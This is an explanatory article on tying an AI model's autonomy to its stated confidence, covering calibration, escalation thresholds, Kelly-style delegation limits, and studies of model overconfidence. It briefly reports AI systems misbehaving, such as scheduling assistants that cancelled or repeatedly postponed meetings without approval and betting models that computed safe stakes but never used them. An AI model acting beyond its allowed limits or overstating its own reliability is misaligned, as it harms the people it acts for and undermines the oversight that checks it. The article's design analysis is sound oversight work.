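# How much autonomy to give an AI model on the strength of its stated confidence

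## What it means to tie an AI's authority to its confidence

Companies now let AI models take some decisions alone, such as answering a customer or changing a piece of software, but few let a model take every decision. A common arrangement makes the model's freedom depend on its confidence. The model reports how likely each answer is to be right, and the system lets it act alone when the number is high and brings in a person when the number is low. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives typical cases, such as a coding agent that reports 92% confidence before it commits a change and a vehicle that reports 0.96 before it changes lanes.

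Tying an AI's authority to its confidence is attractive mostly because it could save labour. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that if people review every answer, the system can work no faster than its reviewers. If nobody reviews anything, every error takes effect. A confidence score would let reviewers spend their time on the doubtful cases, provided the score helps identify them.

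Suppose a shop uses a model to decide refund requests. The shop is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that decides how much the model may do without asking. A staff review costs the shop 1 unit. A wrong decision the model makes alone costs 4 units, whether it pays a fraudster or turns away an honest customer, and a right decision costs nothing. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses the same structure to study how language models choose between acting and asking a person, and also tests a ratio of four to one. A request comes in, and the model proposes to pay it, with a stated confidence of 95%.

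### Where the number comes from

That 95% is a stated confidence, the probability a model reports that its own answer or action is right. Anyone who can send the model a question can get one, even when the company that runs it gives outsiders no access to the model's inner workings.

A system can get a confidence score in other ways. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each one, so a program can average those probabilities over the answer. Or the system can ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. A third method uses a separate estimator, often a small program trained on past answers labeled right or wrong, to predict whether a new answer is right. Some systems ask a second language model to judge the first one's answer.

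These four measures of confidence are not interchangeable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model's token probabilities can be accurate while its stated confidence is poor, or the reverse. Agreement between repeated answers can also mislead, because a model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then drew three more answers to each question. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and all three extra answers repeated the error in four of those cases. Sonnet made eight errors, and all three repeated the error in two.

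Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the question. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words, such as by asking how likely the answer was to be wrong. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the stated confidence moved from one side of 0.8 to the other. If a shop let its model act only when its confidence was above 0.8, the wording of the prompt would determine whether the model or a person handled those requests.

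### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of decisions it gets right at that confidence. If a model gives 95% confidence on each of 100 requests and decides 95 of them correctly, it is calibrated at that level. A model is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share it gets right, and underconfident if it is lower. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates correct decisions from incorrect ones, even if the confidence figures are too high or too low overall.

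The four models in the table are invented. Each decides 100 refund requests and gets 80 right, so they are equally accurate and differ only in their stated confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right decisions | Average gap between stated and actual | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on 40, 70% on 60 | 38 of 40, 42 of 60 | 0 points | 0.69 |
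| C | 99% on 40, 95% on 60 | 38 of 40, 42 of 60 | 17 points | 0.69 |
| D | 95% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 15 points | 0.50 |

The average gap, called expected calibration error, measures calibration. The last column, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence does no better than a coin flip and 1 if it separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

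Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting requests. Its confidence is always the base rate, its overall share of right decisions, so any cut-off lets through either all hundred requests or none. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always gives a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Model B is also calibrated, but the shop can use its confidence to let the forty requests at 95% through, accepting two errors, and send the other sixty to staff.

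Model C sorts the requests as well as B does, but its numbers are wrong. A shop with records of past decisions could correct them by reading C's "99%" as 95% and its "95%" as 70%. Relabelling can't help D distinguish between requests, because D gives them all the same number. Alves and Vermeersch state the general rule that rescaling scores without changing their order can repair calibration but doesn't affect discrimination.

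Their own experiment includes a real case close to model A. A small open model with 2 billion parameters answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage of text that contained the answer, and got about 81% right. Its stated confidence differed from the actual share of right answers by only 7 percentage points on average, which tied for the smallest gap among the eight methods they compared. But no cut-off on stated confidence selected a set of answers that was at least 90% right, so the system could automate none of the work at that target. A trained estimator that read the model's internal activity had a much larger average gap, 22 points, yet could automate 85.5% of the work at the same target. It could do so because it was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.57 for stated confidence.

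Results from a model that small are weak evidence about the models that companies deploy today. Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of their two larger models on trivia. Those scores mean that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but each score rests on fewer than ten errors. Together, the two experiments suggest that discrimination depends on the model and the task, so a principal has to measure it. The makers' own documents are unlikely to help, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families.

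### Gates and sliding scales

Authority is what the model may do without approval. One way to measure it is by the share of a loss budget that is exposed if the model is wrong. The loss budget is the total loss the principal is willing to risk. Suppose the shop's loss budget is 400 units. One refund decision exposes 4 units, or 1% of the budget. Fifty such decisions made before anybody checks expose up to 200 units, or half the budget, although no single decision is riskier.

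The simplest way to tie authority to confidence is a gate, a rule that lets the model act only if its confidence passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the result is either escalation, where a person or a stronger model takes the case, or abstention, where the model declines and nobody else takes it, as when a chatbot replies that it does not know.

Even a well-calibrated model can lose many right answers by abstaining. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71, close to model B's. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, that model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. Escalating to a person keeps those answers available but takes that person's time.

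*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes a sales assistant that decides whether to commit to a price quote after a customer changes an order or asks for a discount. In a test of 1,512 decisions in simulated sales episodes, the assistant settled 38.0% alone and passed 19.5% to the salesperson because its confidence was too low. The remaining 42.5% went to a manager under fixed rules that applied regardless of confidence, such as a ban on discounts above 8%. The assistant took its confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, which differed from its actual accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average. When the same model stated its confidence in words, the gap was 12.5 points.

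The assistant correctly judged whether to commit in 89.4% of the decisions it settled alone, the same rate as a plain program that followed the pricing rules. Any benefit from this gate therefore came from the cases it stopped. The assistant made fewer commitments that later fell below the minimum margin, 2.61% against the program's 4.53%, because it sent some risky quotes to the manager.

In Liu and Du's system, ordinary code compares the confidence with the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead let each language model decide when to escalate, and the models differed widely. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half of its cases was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which belong to the same family. A principal who tells a model to ask "when unsure" therefore doesn't know what threshold it will use.

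A sliding scale has many settings where a gate has two, so the model's authority can grow with its confidence. The shop might let the model issue small refunds on its own at moderate confidence and large ones only at high confidence, or it might let a more confident model take more steps before a person checks its work. Gamblers face a similar problem when they choose what share of their money to bet, and the Kelly criterion is the best-known answer.

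Most published scales of authority use named levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out five: observing only, making proposals, acting after human approval, acting alone within fixed bounds, and delegating to other agents. Even at the proposal level, the scheme can cap the value of what the agent proposes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define their five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. The shop can therefore give a capable model little autonomy, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the model's skill.

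### Adjustable autonomy

Roboticists worked on this problem long before language models. In the late 1990s, in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues considered how a small crew on Mars could run rovers and life-support machinery. A radio signal can take 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back, which rules out steering a rover from Earth for long, and the crew would have little time to steer it themselves. Dorais and colleagues used "adjustable autonomy" to mean a system's ability to change its level of autonomy while it operates. They described autonomy as a sliding scale with several dimensions, including how complex a command the machine carries out and how long it runs unattended. For example, an order to find signs of layering in a rock gives a rover more autonomy than an order to drive ten metres.

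Dorais and colleagues allow a person, another system or the machine itself to change the level of autonomy. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) instead reserves "adjustable" for systems in which only people can change the level and uses "sliding" where the machine may do so. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes a machine-initiated version in which three robots assembled a square frame out of beams. The system recorded how the robots and the human operator had each performed on every subtask, predicted how long each would take, and used the prediction to decide when to ask for help. The robots alone were faster but less reliable than a human at the controls. The mixed arrangement was nearly as fast as the robots alone and more reliable.

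Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, mention earlier work that gave control to the user whenever uncertainty was high, which is in effect a confidence gate. They also report failures in their own system, in which software assistants managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California and learned from examples when to act and when to ask. If the user did not reply within five minutes, the assistant acted anyway. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third postponed a single meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time.

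The first mistake came from a rule that didn't account for how much harm an error could do, and the second from an escalation that nobody answered. The fifty postponements are the most instructive for a sliding scale, because each was a small step that the assistant's learned rule allowed, but together they became a nuisance.

### What 95% could mean for the shop

Suppose the shop's model gives 95% confidence on each of a hundred requests. Staff could review them all for 100 units. The shop would see the same 95% whether the model was like B, D or C in the table, but the cost of letting it act would differ. If it is like B, five of its decisions will be wrong, at a cost of 20 units. If it is like D, twenty will be wrong, at a cost of 80. If it is like C, thirty will be wrong, at a cost of 120, which is more than the reviews would cost.

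Past decisions can help the shop tell these models apart, but only if somebody has checked them, and a few dozen checked decisions still leave a good deal of doubt. There is some reason to expect the model to be overconfident, since most of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested overestimated their own accuracy. The shop still has to decide how much authority the 95% justifies: whether the model may pay this refund alone, how large a refund it may pay, and how many it may pay before someone checks.

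## The rule for a model whose confidence is accurate

Even if the shop knows that its model is calibrated, it still has to choose a confidence threshold above which the model can act alone and a limit on how much can depend on the model's judgement at once. The shop needs only the costs of a review and a mistake to set the threshold. The limit is harder to set, and a wrong probability does far more damage to that choice.

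### A threshold from two costs

A review costs the shop 1 unit and a wrong decision costs 4, so if the model is right with probability *p*, letting it decide costs 4(1 − *p*) on average. That is no more than the cost of a review when *p* is at least 0.75. For any pair of costs,

threshold = 1 − (review cost / error cost).

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the model's confidence is calibrated. It is the break-even probability, the chance of being right at which acting and escalating cost the same on average. At 95% confidence, the model may pay the refund without escalating.

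The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a mistake to the cost of a review. It is 95% when a mistake costs 20 times as much as a review, and 50% when it costs twice as much. The formula assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 5% of cases wrong, at 4 units a mistake, the effective cost of a review rises to 1.2 units and the threshold drops to 70%.

Near the break-even point, a wrong probability does little harm. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, give the example of someone who must book an outdoor or indoor wedding venue months ahead, based on a rough guess at the chance of rain. If the guess and the true chance are on the same side of the break-even point, the choice of venue is still right. Otherwise, the loss is proportional to the distance between the true chance and the break-even point. For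 the shop, the loss is 4 times that distance. If the model has a 70% chance of getting a request right, letting it decide has an expected loss of 1.2 units, only 0.2 more than a review. Small errors rarely put a case on the wrong side of the break-even point, and the loss is small when they do, so the average loss grows roughly with the square of the error.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a model overstates its chances of being right by a fixed amount, the effective threshold falls by the same amount. With a 15-point overstatement, the shop's 75% gate lets through requests that the model has only a 60% chance of getting right, at an expected loss of 1.6 units each. That is wasteful, but the shop can't lose more than 4 units on any single decision.

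### From a threshold to a stake

The gate's result is the same at 76% confidence as at 99%, and the same with 4 units at risk as with 400, provided the review cost rises in proportion. Suppose a line of kettles proves faulty, and a hundred customers claim refunds under the same warranty clause. The model's reading of the clause is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, while staff would have to go through each customer's papers separately. The shop has to decide how many of these claims the model may settle before anyone checks.

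Minimising expected cost would lead the shop to take reckless risks. Compared with a review, a right decision saves 1 unit and a wrong one loses 3, because the shop would have spent 1 on the review anyway. At 95% confidence, each claim the model settles saves an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 units. The shop therefore maximises its expected gain by risking its whole loss budget on every such batch. The first mistake would wipe out the budget, and the chance of getting through fifty batches without one is about 8%.

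Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, dealt with the same difficulty in gambling. Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a noisy private wire while bets are still open. If the gambler bets everything each time, his expected winnings are as high as they can be, but he is certain to go broke if he carries on. Kelly had him bet a fixed fraction *f* of his money instead. If each unit staked brings *b* units of profit, a win multiplies his money by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. When he wins with probability *p*, the logarithm of his money grows on average, per bet, by

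*g*(*f*) = *p* log(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

Kelly used the logarithm because repeated bets multiply a gambler's money. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. The best fraction is at the top of the curve, where its slope is zero:

*pb* / (1 + *bf*) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*).

Multiplying out gives *bf* = *pb* − (1 − *p*), and therefore

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

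This is the Kelly fraction. If it is negative, the gambler should not bet. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives the version for uneven payoffs.

Applying the formula to an AI model's authority is an extrapolation from gambling, with no established literature behind it. In the refund example, the shop risks 3 units to gain 1, so *b* is 1/3 and the Kelly fraction is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. The fraction is zero at 75%, so the formula gives the same threshold for acting as the gate. At 95% it is 0.80. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, rewrites the stake as the distance from the break-even probability to the model's confidence, divided by the distance from the break-even probability to certainty. At 95% confidence, that is 20 points out of 25.

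A stake of 0.80 on a loss budget of 400 units is 320 units, or about 106 claims that all depend on one reading of the warranty. An ordinary refund risks only 3 units, less than 1% of the budget, and the Kelly fraction exceeds that once the model's confidence is slightly above 75%. The shop therefore needs only the gate for small, unrelated refunds, and the Kelly limit begins to matter when one mistake can make many decisions wrong.

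### What over-staking costs

The stake of 0.80 is correct only if the model is right 95% of the time when it states 95%. Suppose it is right only 83% of the time. The correct stake is then 4 × 0.83 − 3 = 0.32. The table shows the growth at several stakes and the size of an initial 400-unit budget after 100 such decisions, 83 of them right.

| Share of budget staked | Multiple of the Kelly fraction | Expected log growth per decision | Budget after 100 decisions |
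|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.16 | 0.5 | +0.013 | 1,540 |
| 0.32 | 1 | +0.019 | 2,560 |
| 0.48 | 1.5 | +0.012 | 1,330 |
| 0.64 | 2 | −0.013 | 107 |
| 0.80 | 2.5 | −0.077 | 0.2 |

A shop that trusted the stated 95% would lose almost everything, even though the model is correct about five times in six and is well worth using at a smaller stake.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the model is right 95% of the time but the shop assumes 83% and stakes only 0.32, its budget grows by 0.077 per decision instead of 0.144, which is still about half of the available growth.

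Staking too much can ruin a gambler even when every bet is favourable, because gains and losses multiply. A gambler who loses 50% and then wins 50% is left with 75% of the original money. For small stakes, Thorp gives the growth rate as *mf* − *s*²*f*²/2, where *f* is the fraction of the gambler's money staked, *m* is the average gain per unit staked and *s*² is its variance. The gain rises in proportion to the stake, while the penalty for volatility rises with its square. At twice the Kelly fraction, the penalty equals the gain and growth is zero. In Thorp's example of a coin that wins 53% of the time at even money, the Kelly fraction is 6% and growth stops at just under 12%. A gambler who keeps staking more than that will see the money dwindle towards nothing.

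The factor of two is an approximation that becomes less accurate as stakes get larger. For the shop's model at a true rate of 83%, growth stops at a stake of 0.58, which is 1.8 times the Kelly fraction. At a true rate of 95%, the Kelly fraction is already 0.80, which is too large to double. The margin also depends on what kind of losses can occur. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) compares the standard model with one that finance uses to price options, in which time runs at a random pace. When the Kelly stake in the standard model is 0.06, growth stops at 0.12 in that model but at about 0.08 in the other.

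On Thorp's approximate curve, staking half the Kelly fraction and staking one and a half times the Kelly fraction give the same growth, three-quarters of the maximum, but the larger stake produces swings three times as wide. Farther from the Kelly fraction, the growth rates differ too. A gambler who stakes too little can at worst earn nothing, whereas the logarithm of what remains after a loss falls without limit as the stake approaches the whole budget. Thorp took this asymmetry into account when betting his own money. In a 1994 sports-betting test, he deliberately used conservative estimates of his advantage and still made $123,000 from a $50,000 bankroll in 101 days of betting.

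### Where delegation differs from gambling

Kelly said his theory requires that the gambler be able to reinvest profits and vary the amount of each bet. A gambler also loses his own money, and can win it back later. A company that hands decisions to an AI model may not meet any of these conditions.

The Kelly objective fits better than minimising expected cost where the model's successes enlarge its later budget and its failures shrink it. Kelly makes an exception for a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and does not let him reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected return. A shop is in the same position if it sets aside a fresh 400 units every month and spends any savings elsewhere, because a bad month takes nothing from the next one. It should minimise expected cost, which the gate does.

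The Kelly rule fits best where a model manages money. *KellyBench* (2026) gave AI models £100,000 each to bet on the 2023/24 season of English Premier League football. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 avoided ruin in all five of their runs, and Opus consistently staked a fraction of the Kelly amount. Of the 25 runs in the paper's tally of failures, six ended with nothing. In seven, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never ran that code when placing bets. A model may know the formula and still not use it, so the principal has a reason to enforce the limit in ordinary code.

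Many decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to deploy a software change. If the budget compounds, the shop can check whether the growth rate is positive at the one stake available. The confidence the model needs rises with the stake. At the shop's odds, it needs 75% confidence for a very small decision, 79% for one that risks 32% of the budget and 87% for one that risks 80%.

Other decisions can be scaled naturally. The shop can limit how many claims the model settles between checks, and a company can release a software change to a few users first. For numerical decisions, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes taking a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and the result of an independently validated process. If the usual process would order 100 kettles and the model recommends 160, a weight of one half gives an order of 130.

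The confidence threshold rises when mistakes cost more but review does not. For example, a large refund may take staff no longer to review than a small one. If a mistake on the large refund costs 40 units and review still costs 1, the threshold becomes 0.975, so a model that is 95% confident should not decide it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) includes a similar rule for AI agents, requiring more confidence for more severe actions.

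The gambler's calculation leaves out harm to other people. When the shop wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses money too. Suppose the 4 units are only the shop's loss, and the customer loses another 6. The break-even probability is 75% if the shop counts only its own losses and 90% if it counts everyone's. The customer's 6 units don't come out of the shop's loss budget, so the budget could grow while customers lose money. The shop can correct for this by including customers' losses in the error cost. That works for money it can pay back, but less well for a customer who never agreed to the risk and whom the shop can't compensate.

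Some losses are irreversible. No number of correct refunds will restore a deleted archive or make leaked customer records secret again. The shop could count such a loss as equal to, say, 10,000 reviews, but the threshold would then be 99.99%, and a few hundred checked decisions could never show that a model meets it. Repetition also raises the risk. If each action carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible loss, a thousand independent actions carry a 63% chance of at least one. It is more sensible to set a hard limit that bars the model from taking the action alone, whatever its confidence. *Toward a Science of Intent* includes such limits in what it calls a delegation envelope. The system may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it.

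The principal has to know how large losses can get, even when they are reversible. The usual Kelly formula assumes that a gambler can lose no more than the stake. Thorp gives a version for bets that can lose more, such as selling shares short, with *f* = (*bp* − *aq*)/(*ab*), where *q* is the chance of losing and *a* is the loss per unit staked. If the shop's mistakes cost 6 units instead of the 3 it planned for, the right stake at 95% confidence falls from 0.80 to about 0.33, so underestimating a loss can do as much damage as overstating a probability.

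### Staking less to avoid deep losses

A gambler who knows the odds exactly may still want to stake less than the Kelly fraction, because the fastest growth comes with deep losses along the way. Under Thorp's approximation for small stakes, a full Kelly gambler's chance of ever falling to a given fraction of the starting money equals that fraction, so the chance is one in two of falling to half and one in ten of falling to a tenth. Staking half the Kelly fraction lowers the chance of ever falling to half to one in eight, by his formulas, and keeps three-quarters of the growth. Multiplying the Kelly fraction by a fixed number below 1 is called fractional Kelly.

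The shop can't rely on these round figures, because its stakes are large. Halving a stake of 0.80 preserves 65% of the growth, not three-quarters. At the full stake, a single mistake loses four-fifths of the budget, and a model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten decisions.

*On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) examines a similar bet, with frequent small wins and rare heavy losses. For each unit staked, it gains 0.15 with probability 0.95 and loses 0.95 with probability 0.05. The Kelly fraction is 0.67. A common small-stake shortcut gives 1.43, which means betting everything, and that makes the money shrink. The same shortcut would give 1.7 for the shop at 95%. A gambler who stakes the correct Kelly fraction on the paper's bet should expect a worst fall, from a peak to a later low, of about 90%. Keeping the expected worst fall to 20%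 requires cutting the stake to about 0.1.

A principal can also start from the loss it will tolerate. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, maximise growth subject to a cap on drawdown risk, the probability that wealth ever falls below some share of its starting level. They take as an example a chance of less than 10% of ever losing more than 30%. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they use a stricter condition that guarantees the cap. For a bet with two outcomes, the condition is

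*p*(1 + *bf*)^(−λ) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)^(−λ) ≤ 1.

λ measures aversion to risk and equals the logarithm of the permitted probability divided by the logarithm of the minimum share of wealth. In their example, λ is log 0.1 / log 0.7, or about 6.46. If the Kelly fraction breaks the condition, the gambler lowers the stake until the condition holds. With the shop's odds and 95% confidence, the stake falls from 0.80 to about 0.30, and growth falls to roughly half its maximum. The same λ also limits the chance of ever losing half the budget to about 1%. Choosing the fraction this way seems better than picking one half by custom, because the shop can say which loss it is trying to avoid.

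How much growth to give up is a matter of taste. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that maximising log growth is right only for someone who values money logarithmically, and that no run of bets is long enough to guarantee a good result. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts both points but defends the method. He simulated 1,000 series of 700 bets, each series starting with 1,000 and each bet having an average gain of 14% on the stake. Full Kelly staking finished above 100,000 in 166 series, compared with one for half Kelly. It also finished at or below 500 in 84 series, compared with 10 for half Kelly, and its worst series ended with 18.

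*Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (Ziemba and MacLean, 2011) relates the fraction of the Kelly bet an investor stakes to a standard measure of risk aversion. Staking half the Kelly bet suits an investor whose satisfaction with wealth *w* follows −1/*w*, which gives large losses more weight than the logarithm does. The match is exact under one common model of share prices and can be poor otherwise. A company that would have to stop operating if it lost most of its budget has good reason to be that averse to loss, however accurate its AI model's confidence is.

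Doubt about the probability is a separate reason to stake less, though it can lead to the same arithmetic. Morse shows that multiplying the Kelly fraction by *k* has the same effect as replacing the gambler's probability with a weighted average that gives weight *k* to the gambler's own figure and 1 − *k* to the break-even probability. If the shop halves its stake from 0.80 to 0.40, it acts as if the model's 95% were 85%, halfway to the break-even 75%. Anyone who sees only the 0.40 can't tell whether the shop fears a large loss or distrusts the 95%.

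The shop should therefore record the two discounts separately. Checking more past decisions can show that the 95% is accurate and justify a smaller discount for doubt. It would not change the discount for drawdown, because even a model that is right exactly 95% of the time will sometimes make two mistakes in a row.

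## How often models are right when they say they are confident

In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured the gap between models' stated confidence and their actual success rates. They mostly used coding tasks and quiz questions rather than anything like refund requests, so the shop can't use their results to calculate how much to correct its model's stated confidence. But it can learn from them how large the gap may be and what makes it larger or smaller.

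### Coding agents that predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose fixes average 107 lines of code. For each task, one copy of the model wrote a fix. Another copy estimated the chance that the fix would work, once before the first copy started, once after reading the finished fix, and once after reading it with instructions to look for bugs first.

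| Model | Fixes that worked | Average estimate before work | Average estimate on review | Average estimate after bug search | AUROC (before, review, bug search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

The low AUROCs are a worse problem than the inflated averages, which could be corrected using past results. When reviewing fixes, all three models were barely better than chance at telling working ones from broken ones. Each figure is rough because it is based on 100 tasks, and GPT's 0.58 is compatible with anything from 0.46 to 0.70.

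All three models' estimates separated good fixes from bad ones slightly better before the work began than after the models read the finished fix, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one case, the estimate of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% on review, but the fix failed.

The instruction to look for bugs lowered every model's estimates, but it lowered GPT's by almost the same amount on working fixes (11 points) as on broken ones (12 points). Recalibrating GPT's ordinary review estimates, without a bug search, cut the average gap between estimate and outcome to 1 point, compared with 30 points after the bug search. Because GPT's estimates barely distinguish working fixes from broken ones, most of the corrected estimates must be close to 35%, much as model A's estimates all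 equal its base rate. The bug search lowered Claude's and Gemini's estimates more on broken fixes than on working ones (16 points versus 8 for Claude). A principal would want this effect, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

A second opinion from another company's model may not help either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a fix would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

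### Experience, long tasks and training

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a milder version of the problem on shorter tasks. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 Python problems. All the models were overconfident, but most could tell easy problems from hard ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart. Only the Claude family became less overconfident as its models became more capable.

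Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to solve a problem. The model could accept or decline, earning $1 if it accepted and succeeded and losing $1 if it accepted and failed. They told it the result of each contract it accepted. They chose the problems so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even, while one that judged its own ability perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

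By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet had become choosier, making use of its existing ability to tell which problems it could solve. That ability had not improved. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, so anyone who looked only at its stated confidence would have missed most of the improvement. Barkan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in both experiments so that models could not solve a problem while estimating their chances. This may make the models look worse than they are in normal use.

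On longer tasks, the error in a model's stated confidence can change as it works. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every action on a set of software problems, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Opus 4.5. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three-quarters, below the true success rate of 27%. The drop was no smaller on tasks it went on to solve. The two teams used different models, tasks and questions, so the cause of the difference is unclear. A principal who measures the error at the start of a task and applies the same correction near the end may adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

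Long tasks can also make confidence look more informative than it is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) ran a GPT-5.1 agent on simulated shopping, household and website tasks. The agent was overconfident on all five benchmarks, by an average of 24 to 66 points. On the household tasks, a score that combined the agent's confidence at every step predicted success with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. This was mostly because the score depended on the number of steps, and long runs tended to fail. When Matsnev replaced the confidence figures with random numbers, the AUROCs were still 0.92 to 0.94, and ranking the runs from shortest to longest gave 0.96 to 0.99.

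Training can make a model's stated confidence somewhat better at distinguishing success from failure. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent of 7 billion parameters for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome of the task. Its AUROCs rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of that again came from the position in the run and the length of the output. With those effects removed, the trained agent still reached 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained one stayed near chance. In live tests, the trained agent was better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That would make its confidence more useful for deciding which requests to hand over at the outset than for deciding whether to stop a job halfway.

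### Errors in both directions

Overconfidence is common but not universal. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which came from a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The answers go against stereotype, since the teenager's is the most formal and the oldest writer's is about hockey tickets. Each model also stated its confidence in each match.

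| Model | Matches that were right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The most accurate model's stated confidence was 27 points below its accuracy, and the least accurate model was the most confident. For five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher on wrong answers. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they were likely to mislead, so the table can't show how these models do on ordinary work. It does show that lowering every model's stated confidence by the same amount to correct for "AI overconfidence" would make some of the figures less accurate.

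The reliability of a model's stated confidence also depends on the language of the request. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with the probabilities that seven models assigned to their answer options on a multiple-choice test. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. In African languages, the average calibration gap was 56 points for stated confidence and 43 for the option probabilities. On a second test, the difference was small. A shop that checked its model only on English requests would not know how large the error is for customers who write in another language.

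### What inflates stated confidence

A model's confidence in an answer depends partly on whose answer it appears to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gave six open models a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer was presented either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. The models' stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference was 27 points when models chose from phrases such as "high" and "very high", and 16 points on a measure based on token probabilities.

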